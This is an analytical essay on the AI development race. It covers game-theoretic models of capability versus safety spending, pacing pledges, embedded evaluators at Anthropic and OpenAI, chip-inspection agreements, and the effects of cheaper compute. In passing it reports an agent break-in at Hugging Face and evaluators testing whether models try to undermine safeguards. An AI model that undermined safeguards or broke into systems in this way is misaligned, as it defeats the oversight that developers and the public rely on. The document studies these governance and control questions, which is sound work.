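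The formula doesn't include the cost of checking, partly because the developers in the model never make an agreement, so there is nothing to inspect. Gan also tries a version in which compute doubles only every 20 months. Ending the contest first then closes 89% of the gap instead of 91%. This suggests that the result doesn't depend much on how fast compute grows, although Gan doesn't vary the price of compute.

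### Audits, restraint by one developer and open publication

In Gan's model, if auditors make every developer use 25% of its compute for safety research instead of 5%, the racing developers raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk then falls only from 75% to 53.6%, whereas under a common rule with the same safety share it would be 4.1%. However, the racing developers would have no compute left for customers, which is possible only because the model does not count revenue from customers. Real developers need that revenue, so the result probably exaggerates how much they would speed up.

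Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. But they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tests, this speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the risk reduction. Developers speed up because further delay reduces risk by less when systems are safer, while the benefit of arriving early is unchanged. Gan therefore expects the audits in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, to reduce risk without slowing the race.

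Restraint by one developer also helps less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as a common rule would achieve. The other two are still competing for the prize, and a catastrophe at either would destroy the careful developer too. The rivals slow down only because the prize is large. With a smaller prize, a modest slowdown by one developer would make the others speed up. Zuckerberg's example of Meta delaying its Muse agent is compatible with this result, since a company can hold back alone without being able to remove the danger its rivals create.

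Open publication would have a much larger effect. If every developer immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and the contest would end. Each developer's research would also move the whole industry forward, so a developer would share the benefits of its speed as widely as the risks. Gan shows that developers would then choose the same pace as under a common rule, without needing one.

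AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses similar reasoning. It proposes requiring developers to spend perhaps 25% of their compute on safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. A developer that secretly used this compute for capability research would be using its own compute to help all its competitors as well as itself. Regulators would therefore have less need to decide which research counts as safety. The paper also acknowledges that developers who had to publish everything might keep their most advanced code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

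Gan's result holds only if developers publish all their findings immediately. A developer that delayed publishing a finding by a few months would gain a head start, and any research it kept private would bring back part of the contest. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Cheap verification would help because somebody would have to check that developers were withholding nothing. Developers' current information-sharing norm covers risks and incidents, and extending it to their most valuable discoveries would be far more demanding.

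### How much the numbers can support

Gan's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for the results. Several of the paper's inputs come from the AI Futures Project, including the three companies, the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk. The group gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

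The model also can't show that developers race, because Gan assumes they do and chose κ so that racing developers would spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The model does show how strong the contest must be to explain a race at that speed. Without a contest, a developer would accept a month of delay whenever V was at least 0.75%, but V is about 8.3% at 50% spending. If developers really do spend that much, something else must be making them hurry.

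The contest accounts for less of the gap when the danger is lower. If the race starts with a 15% risk, ending the contest first closes only 35% of the gap. Below a risk of about 11.8%, no value of κ makes developers choose a 50% share, because delay is worth so little that they would go faster even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks below that limit, at 5% to 10%. Gan replies that the model assumes a fast takeoff, so its risk should be higher than in estimates that don't assume one. That is reasonable, but a reader who doubts the fast takeoff has little reason to accept the 65% figure.

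A takeoff shorter than about 13 months causes a different failure. Each month is then so dangerous that developers can reduce their exposure by hurrying, and again no value of κ produces a 50% share. At the original value of κ, developers race harder and spend 95% of their compute on capability research. The contest still matters in those cases, so the failure concerns the assumed speed of the race more than its cause.

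The model's most serious limit for judging norms is that developers choose once and never respond to each other, so reputation and reciprocity cannot work. A promise to follow the common rule would not hold in the model because each developer would gain by speeding up again. Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation is usually easier when companies interact repeatedly, because they can build trust and retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms do respond to each other and can see each other's capabilities, but they still pace themselves only when the risk is high enough.

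### The reply that a law would do

Someone who thinks the norms are unnecessary can accept all of this and still object that a law could set the common rule instead. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require its developers to pace themselves, with little preparation. In one version, developers would reserve 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Auditors with extensive access would check the shares. The group also considers voluntary limits on risk, but calls them "very fragile" because if one company defected, everyone could go back to racing.

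OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* similarly argues that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". If the leading developers together count as a "special interest group", that would also rule out leaving the common rule to a private agreement among them.

Askell and colleagues warn that regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology and may react too slowly. Developers could therefore need norms while they wait for a law, and for matters that it doesn't cover. But their examples suggest that norms work better when backed by a regulator. The nuclear industry's INPO has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme of self-regulation. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor INPO's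 programme and impose meaningful sanctions, while Responsible Care has no such agreement with a regulator.

A national law also binds only the developers in that country. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers halted, so a US law might gain a year at most. In Gan's model, a common rule that can delay arrival by only 12 months leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. That is well below 75%, but far above the 6% that developers could reach if no rival were outside the rule. A US law could replace a norm among American developers, but they would still need to cooperate with developers elsewhere.

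Any common rule, legal or voluntary, also leaves developers in the same relative positions, and a developer that secretly breaks it still improves its odds of winning the prize. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on agreements between countries, finds that cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains by cooperating. Cheap verification would make that condition easier to meet, so even if developers still need a common rule, they may not have to trust one another to follow it.

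## The view that cheap checking turns norms into inspected agreements

On a third view, cooperation on safety has been weak because developers can't check on one another. A company that slows down can't tell whether its rivals have too, so it promises little. Cheap verification would let it promise more, making serious cooperation possible. Cooperation would still be necessary, just as a speed limit is still necessary when cameras make it easier to enforce.

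In the assurance game, a developer that distrusts its rival goes Fast. With an inspector inside the rival, it could promise to be Careful for as long as the inspector reports that the rival is Careful too. That promise is less risky because the developer can drop it once the rival stops being Careful, though a slow inspector would leave it exposed for longer. The norm has become an agreement with written terms, someone to check them and a consequence for breaking them, which is the most important of the three in the prisoner's dilemma.

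*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) applies the same reasoning to states, which may refuse an agreement if they can't tell whether others are keeping it. According to the report, research on verification now could make more agreements possible later, but some rules, such as detailed limits on AI in mobile weapons, will probably remain very hard to check.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

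In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter about this problem that Klein raised with Huang. The signatories warn that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

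The signatories ask for the ability to slow down but not for a slowdown, which may be why people from competing companies could agree on the text. By late July, 1,171 people had signed it, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

The personal comments published with the statement differ on how far to go and who should start. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants developers to coordinate to slow the race, not just to have the option. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic considers American support for the effort "existential". The statement doesn't specify when anyone should use the tools or what would justify using them.

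### Amodei's three steps

Two months later, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make models safer. Pacing, as he uses the term, allows training to continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

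The plan begins with embedded evaluators, who would verify whether a developer follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the training process. Amodei suggests independent teams such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If the evaluators find that a company has broken its word, they would report it. The company may then lose trust, customers or staff, but the evaluators can't fine it or stop a training run.

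Evaluators need to be inside the company because testing a finished model reveals only part of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before outsiders usually test a model. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use.

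Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Someone would have to verify that each developer complies with both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei expects voluntary work on standards to go better with permanent evaluators in place. If the arrangement is voluntary, a breach would mainly give the other companies a reason to stop holding back. Amodei wants government support for this step, partly because competition law may forbid some of the limits.

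The last step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, above all the United States and China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Governments would have to verify something different at each level. No court could enforce such a deal against either country, so if one side broke it, the other's main response would be to stop complying.

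Neither government welcomed the idea. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) applauds these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline would help the governments share information but wouldn't let either inspect the other.

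The November essay also proposes legislation under which a breach reported by an evaluator could lead to a ban as well as bad publicity. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, government agencies or authorised auditors could block models that pose an unacceptable risk. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would stop a model from building its own successor without human involvement. Regulators could also block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards had not kept up.

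### What became of the evaluator pledges

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman called employee-like access "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. By December both companies had let evaluators in, on quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR had started to receive employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, described assessments involving four organisations.

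| Developer | Evaluator | Task and access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with office space, company hardware and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Early-stage work on testing models, with less access than METR |
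| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, examining whether models try to undermine safeguards |
| OpenAI | METR | Looks for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Works on site for six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

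METR has the strongest position of the outside evaluators at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

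Apollo Research plans to publish two reports from its work at OpenAI, under terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential.

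These terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised, because the assignments are short and access to staff is limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators but concludes that it doesn't meet the pledge.

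Even with METR's access to Anthropic, the public can't see much of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. A rival reading the report must therefore rely on METR's judgement, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's word if METR is competent and independent.

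The Accenture arrangement raises more doubt about independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

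Anthropic's slowdown is the kind of conduct an evaluator could usefully check. In November the company said it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one. It accepts that some delay probably happened, since Anthropic's prospectus also mentioned one and a false statement there carries legal risk. An evaluator who could see the training schedule could settle the question, which would give a competitor deciding whether to slow down too better evidence than a prospectus.

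### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its Plan A proposal in July 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI. Each could then take time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

The agreement would start with each country declaring its compute. Inspectors would then count the chips and compare the totals. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports a target of tracking 98.5% of chips through audited data centres ("whitesites"). The audits would show whether owners were using the chips as agreed, which a count can't show. The two countries would also make their research more transparent to each other. Planned Obsolescence favours this openness because people could learn which research is dangerous and stop doing it.

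Plan A would pause AI development only temporarily. Its timeline runs to 2040 and allows rapid growth in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, developers would pause at models as capable as human geniuses and work on alignment before putting millions of them to use.

The untracked 1.5% could matter a great deal. If the two countries had 20 million advanced chips between them, 300,000 would go uncounted. If training a dangerous model took a million chips running for a year, a secret project with all 300,000 would need more than three years. If better chips and methods cut the requirement to a tenth, it would need four months. Cheaper compute can therefore undo some of what cheaper verification achieves. Plan A assumes that the verification technology would take one or two years to develop, and that developers could not assemble dangerous amounts of untrackable compute for about ten years. If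 they could do so sooner, the agreement could fail even with honest inspectors.

Plan A has the most detailed timetable and arrangements for chips of any proposal. A rival proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is more fully drafted, with the full text of an example agreement and a detailed commentary. It also has a stricter aim, which is to hold back superintelligence until people can develop it safely. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information and that industry would bear costs, but says that racing is more dangerous.

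### The arms-control precedent

Supporters of inspected agreements point out that rivals have accepted inspectors before. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear weapons sites. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, suggests a similar arrangement for data centres. Inspectors would count chips, look for signs of tampering, audit security and install cameras. MIRI calls these methods "low tech", which qualifies the claim in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world lacks the tools. For counting chips, getting governments to admit inspectors may be harder than the technical work.

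The precedent is weaker for limits on what the chips do. Amodei cites SALT, the American and Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles, as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions. The 1963 test ban treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance. On this reading, an AI agreement would start with the number and location of chips, and would limit the pace of research only once inspectors could work inside the data centres.

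### Three objections

An agreement among the leading developers leaves everyone else free to carry on. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, governance can't be limited to one coalition. It proposes giving a broader international body the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the country behind sees catastrophe as worse, but cutting its chip supply doesn't end it.

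Supporters of Plan A can reply that their agreement includes China, the country whose absence would most worry American developers. The two countries could also refuse to supply chips to anyone who stayed out. This reply answers much of the objection while advanced chips remain scarce and hard to make. It would be weaker if compute were so abundant that outsiders no longer needed the members' chips.

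Inspection can also reassure people without changing what companies do. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter only because serious government penalties back them up. The number of inspectors matters too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

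One reply is that companies can't as easily use evaluators just for appearances if evaluators can tell the public when a company has removed evidence from their reports. METR's account of Anthropic's redactions is an example. The legislation that Amodei proposed in November would also create penalties if Congress passed it. For now, evaluators can tell developers about one another but can't punish anyone. That may be enough in an assurance game, but Karpf's objection holds in a prisoner's dilemma.

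Finally, a shared pace may suit the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. There is some support for this suspicion in Amodei's September essay, where he promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

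Whether leading developers benefit depends on the rule. A freeze would preserve their lead, which smaller developers complain about. If regulators hold back only models above a capability threshold, the leader reaches it first and has to wait, so followers can catch up. Amodei's proposal for thresholds is closer to the second rule, although smaller companies might struggle to afford the safeguards needed to pass. Inspectors could check compliance with either rule, so cheap verification would not stop the leaders from choosing the one that favours them.

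## How cheaper compute changes spending on safety and the number of developers

Inspectors can check how a developer divides its compute between safety and capability, but the price of compute affects how the developer wants to divide it. A lower price makes it cheaper both to do safety work and to train stronger models, and it may allow developers that have never agreed to any norm to enter the field.

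### When a lower compute price raises safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models when a lower compute price makes developers safer. Each developer buys compute at a set price and splits it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the contest equals its share of the developers' total performance. In the main version, if a disaster occurs at any developer, no developer receives the prize and each suffers a further loss.

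Two formulas give what the compute buys:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of not causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means 9-to-1 odds, or a 90% chance of avoiding one. The constants A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β set how fast safety and performance grow with compute. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the safety or performance.

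θ stands for the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves its safety unless the developer spends more compute on safety. If θ is 0, performance makes no difference to safety. Below 0, a more capable system is safer for the same safety compute.

When the developers are identical, a lower compute price raises safety if θ is less than α/β and lowers it if θ is greater than α/β.

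To see why, suppose that α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is at θ = 1, and that the price falls far enough for every developer to buy four times as much compute for both performance and safety. Performance doubles, and the extra safety compute alone would double safety too, but the higher performance divides safety by 2^θ.

| θ | Safety before | Safety after | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
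|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 12.7 | rises from 90% to 93% |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | stays at 90% |
| 1.5 | 9 | 6.4 | falls from 90% to 86% |

If θ is 1.5, a developer would need eight times as much safety compute, rather than four times, to stay at 90%. Developers in the model use less than that, so cheaper compute leaves everyone less safe.

It is hard to say which side of the line real developers are on. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which, as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates. This suggests that α/β might be close to 1, although making a chatbot avoid harmful answers is much easier than keeping an agent under control.

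θ is harder still. Jensen and colleagues expect it to be low where only safe products sell, and give driverless cars as an example. Zuckerberg's claim that laboratories neglecting alignment will fall behind amounts to saying that θ is low for AI agents too. The break-in at Hugging Face points the other way, since less capable agents would probably not have managed it. If θ is high, cheap compute strengthens the case for a norm on safety spending, because developers left to themselves will let safety fall as prices do.

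Jensen and colleagues found these results by computer and did not prove them. Their program keeps changing each developer's spending to the best response to the others' spending until no developer would change, and they ran it for many values of the constants. In the model, developers choose only once, and none can enter or leave the contest.

The result changes if only one developer gets cheaper compute. A small discount can reduce overall safety unless θ is low. With a large enough discount, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without losing. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, whereas a developer that valued extra performance for its own sake would keep spending on it. Even with a fixed prize, safety improves because one company no longer has competition, which a government might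 not want.

Cheaper compute for the more careful developer, the one that expects to lose more from a disaster, doesn't always improve overall safety. Its rival may cut back on safety to keep up, and may cut more than the careful developer adds.

### Why more compute need not relax a contest

A developer with plenty of compute can still have a reason to skimp on safety to improve its chance of winning. Suppose two labs have 100 units of compute each and spend 90 on performance and 10 on safety. Assume that performance is proportional to compute and that each lab's chance of winning is its share of their total performance, so each has a 50% chance. If one lab moves 5 units from safety to performance, it has 95 of the 185 units spent on performance, and its chance rises to 51.4%.

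If both budgets double, each lab spends 180 on performance and 20 on safety. A lab that moves 10 units from safety to performance then has 190 of the 370 performance units, and its chance again rises to 51.4%. In both cases, the lab gives up half its safety compute for the same gain. If the other lab does the same, both return to 50% with half the safety work.

The example assumes that the labs need twice as much safety compute when their total compute doubles. If they need more or less than that, the temptation to cut safety work changes. In each row of the table below, one lab moves half of its safety compute to performance.

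| Budget and safety needs | Compute per lab | Needed for safety | Chance of winning after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 51.4% |
| Budget doubles, safety needs double | 200 | 20 | 51.4% |
| Budget doubles, safety needs stay the same | 200 | 10 | 50.6% |
| Budget grows tenfold, safety needs stay the same | 1,000 | 10 | 50.1% |
| Budget doubles, safety needs quadruple | 200 | 40 | 52.9% |

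More abundant compute therefore reduces the temptation to skip safety work only where the compute that work needs grows more slowly than the developer's total. The temptation falls most for a fixed set of tests. Once the tests use a thousandth of a developer's compute, the developer gains almost nothing by skipping them, so a norm of running shared tests becomes easy to keep. Having a second model check every answer takes more compute as customers ask more questions. The compute needed for research into controlling more capable models may grow faster than the developer's total, and a norm requiring that research would then become harder to keep as compute became more abundant.

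Cheap compute might also speed up safety research, but that wouldn't be enough to rule out a race in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the risk grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety knowledge, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the fastest possible development. The gap then grows very slowly, so a firm that races runs little extra risk.

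### Whether customers or research should give up compute

A developer that uses more of its compute for safety has to take it from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. The paper uses the same 18-month takeoff and 75% risk as Gan's model of three racing developers, but with one developer whose compute a regulator can allocate. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

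Taking compute for safety from customers gives them less service during the takeoff but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research slows progress, and moving one percentage point delays the end of the takeoff by about 0.11 months. Safety knowledge then has longer to build up before each new capability arrives, so this cuts the hazard by 25% more than taking the same point from customers.

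Slower research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for the compute that becomes available when the takeoff ends and the developer no longer needs capability research. How much this matters depends on how much of that compute customers could use. In Gan's main scenario, the safety compute should all come from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff. Below that threshold, some of the safety compute should come from capability research.

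The regulator in the main comparison lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff. Within that limit, a developer that takes compute only from customers can raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8% and keep it there. Customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. They lose more than a fifth of their compute but a smaller share of the value, because Gan assumes that they give up the least valuable uses first. Using more of the safety compute early reduces the risk further for the same loss to customers.

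| Share of compute spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 26% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% halfway through the capability gains | 51% |

Early spending works better for two reasons. Early findings protect against nearly all of the later danger, most of which arrives in the last few months. The developer also has weaker models and fewer chips at the start, so customers lose less when it diverts a given share of its chips from them. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best schedule reduces it to 14%. Slowing capability research as well would improve on the best schedule by less than one percentage point, unless customers were willing to give up much more.

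These figures come from an invented scenario, like those in Gan's other paper, and they describe what a regulator could achieve with a developer that obeys. They also assume that safety learning depends on the share of compute the developer spends on safety, not the amount. Under this assumption, five percent of a data centre would produce no more safety knowledge per month after the data centre doubled in size. If that is even roughly true, abundant compute won't make AI safer unless developers also decide to spend a larger share of it on safety.

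A developer with rivals would view the two sources of compute for safety differently from a regulator. Taking compute from customers reduces the developer's revenue but doesn't delay its capabilities, so it keeps its place in the race. A norm of taking safety compute from customers should therefore be less tempting to break than a norm of slowing down. The difference is smaller if developers need that revenue to buy their next chips, which is not part of Gan's model.

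Anthropic's accounts suggest that developers should fund at least part of their safety spending by slowing capability research. Gan cites the company's registration statement for a share sale, which shows that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went on research, internal use and free users. Gan calculates that once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, slowing it is cheaper than diverting compute from customers, whatever customers could do with the freed chips. Free users and internal use may account for enough of the 73% to bring capability research below 64%. But if Gan is right, the cheapest way for a company like Anthropic to fund more safety would also make it lose ground to its rivals.

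### More developers near the frontier

The analysis so far holds the number of developers fixed, but cheaper compute lets more companies afford to compete. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. The industry as a whole then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe once somebody builds it. In Gan's model of the race, each developer also races harder as the number of developers grows, provided that the total danger at a given speed stays the same.

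Cheap compute would also give each firm more to spend. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it may also make AGI safer, because they can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Above the critical number of firms, where they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda explains that these firms keep racing because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

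Cheaper compute can therefore help at first and then do harm, if it attracts enough new firms to pass the critical number. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. Cohere and other smaller developers would object to that for the reasons they gave against a coordinated slowdown. Voluntary restraint can also help in the model, because a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer pace should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

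More developers also make it harder to trust that everyone is being careful. Suppose a developer in the assurance game will be Careful only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all its rivals will be. It is 90% sure of each one, and they decide independently. With two rivals, the chance that both are Careful is 81%, so the developer is Careful too. With four rivals the chance is 66%, just too low, and with nine it is 39%, so the norm fails even though each developer is as trustworthy as before.

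A newcomer may never have joined the norm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run. It also says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against those that put speed first. A newcomer can free-ride on the leaders' published safety research and move faster by skipping the measures that slow the leaders down. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, expects a more decentralised market to make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to coordinate on safety practices.

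Not every company that could afford to compete will rush to do so. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments, so too few may enter rather than too many. But they also find that a first-mover advantage can make firms release products too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. This seems to apply to companies that train similar models on similar chips.

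### How one release can undo the restraint of many

For some dangers, the least careful developer matters more than the average one. In the main version of their model, Jensen and colleagues multiply the developers' individual chances of avoiding a disaster to get the chance that all of them avoid one. If nine developers each have a 99.9% chance and a tenth has a 50% chance, the combined chance is just under 50%. Even if the nine eliminated their remaining risk, it would rise by less than half a percentage point.

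Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) is the clearest case. Anyone who downloads them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Suppose three leading developers offer their models' hacking abilities only to approved security teams, and a fourth publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Attackers will use the fourth model, so the other three will have lost business while making the public hardly any safer.

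If the fourth developer is some way behind, the leaders' restraint at least delays public access to a dangerous ability. Bellamy estimates that his institute's open-weight model is six months behind, in which case the delay could last at most six months. Security teams could use that time to repair the weaknesses that the models had found. If the leaders held their model back for nine months, they would give up sales for the last three even though the open model had already made the ability public.

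However, followers depend partly on the leaders. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that developers quickly copy, reverse-engineer and distil one another's AI (distilling means training a new model on an existing model's answers). Racing ahead therefore often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind. If that is right, some followers should also slow down when the leaders hold back, because outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer has not released. How much they slow down depends on how much of their progress comes from copying rather than from their own compute, and cheaper compute makes them less dependent on copying.

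### What is becoming cheap and what is not

Copying and better methods make it cheaper to match a level of capability that another developer has already reached, while reaching the frontier can become more expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that the best model costs $1 billion to train this year. A year later, a company can match it for $300 million, but the new best model costs $3 billion. A company with $500 million can then build a model that nobody could have built two years earlier, but it is further from being able to afford the best one.

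Large technology companies were still spending heavily on computing capacity in late 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which own much of the world's AI computing power, together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts their planned total for the whole year at between $720 billion and $740 billion. Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

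Even Google, Meta and Amazon have trouble paying for compute. They had $36.4 billion of cash left after their investments in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon alone invested $75.8 billion in that later quarter. Few newcomers could raise that much, although a developer can rent compute without building its own data centres, as Anthropic does.

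Several companies report that they can't get enough compute. High spending alone wouldn't prove that compute is scarce, since companies sometimes build too much. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less. Anthropic states in its filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. Its quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure quadrupled within a year to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Meta told investors that its Muse agent needs a great deal of computing power, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

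Governments restrict supply as well. American export rules ban selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, though LaC News24 notes that those companies can still use such chips remotely. Compute may stay scarce for them even if its price falls everywhere else.

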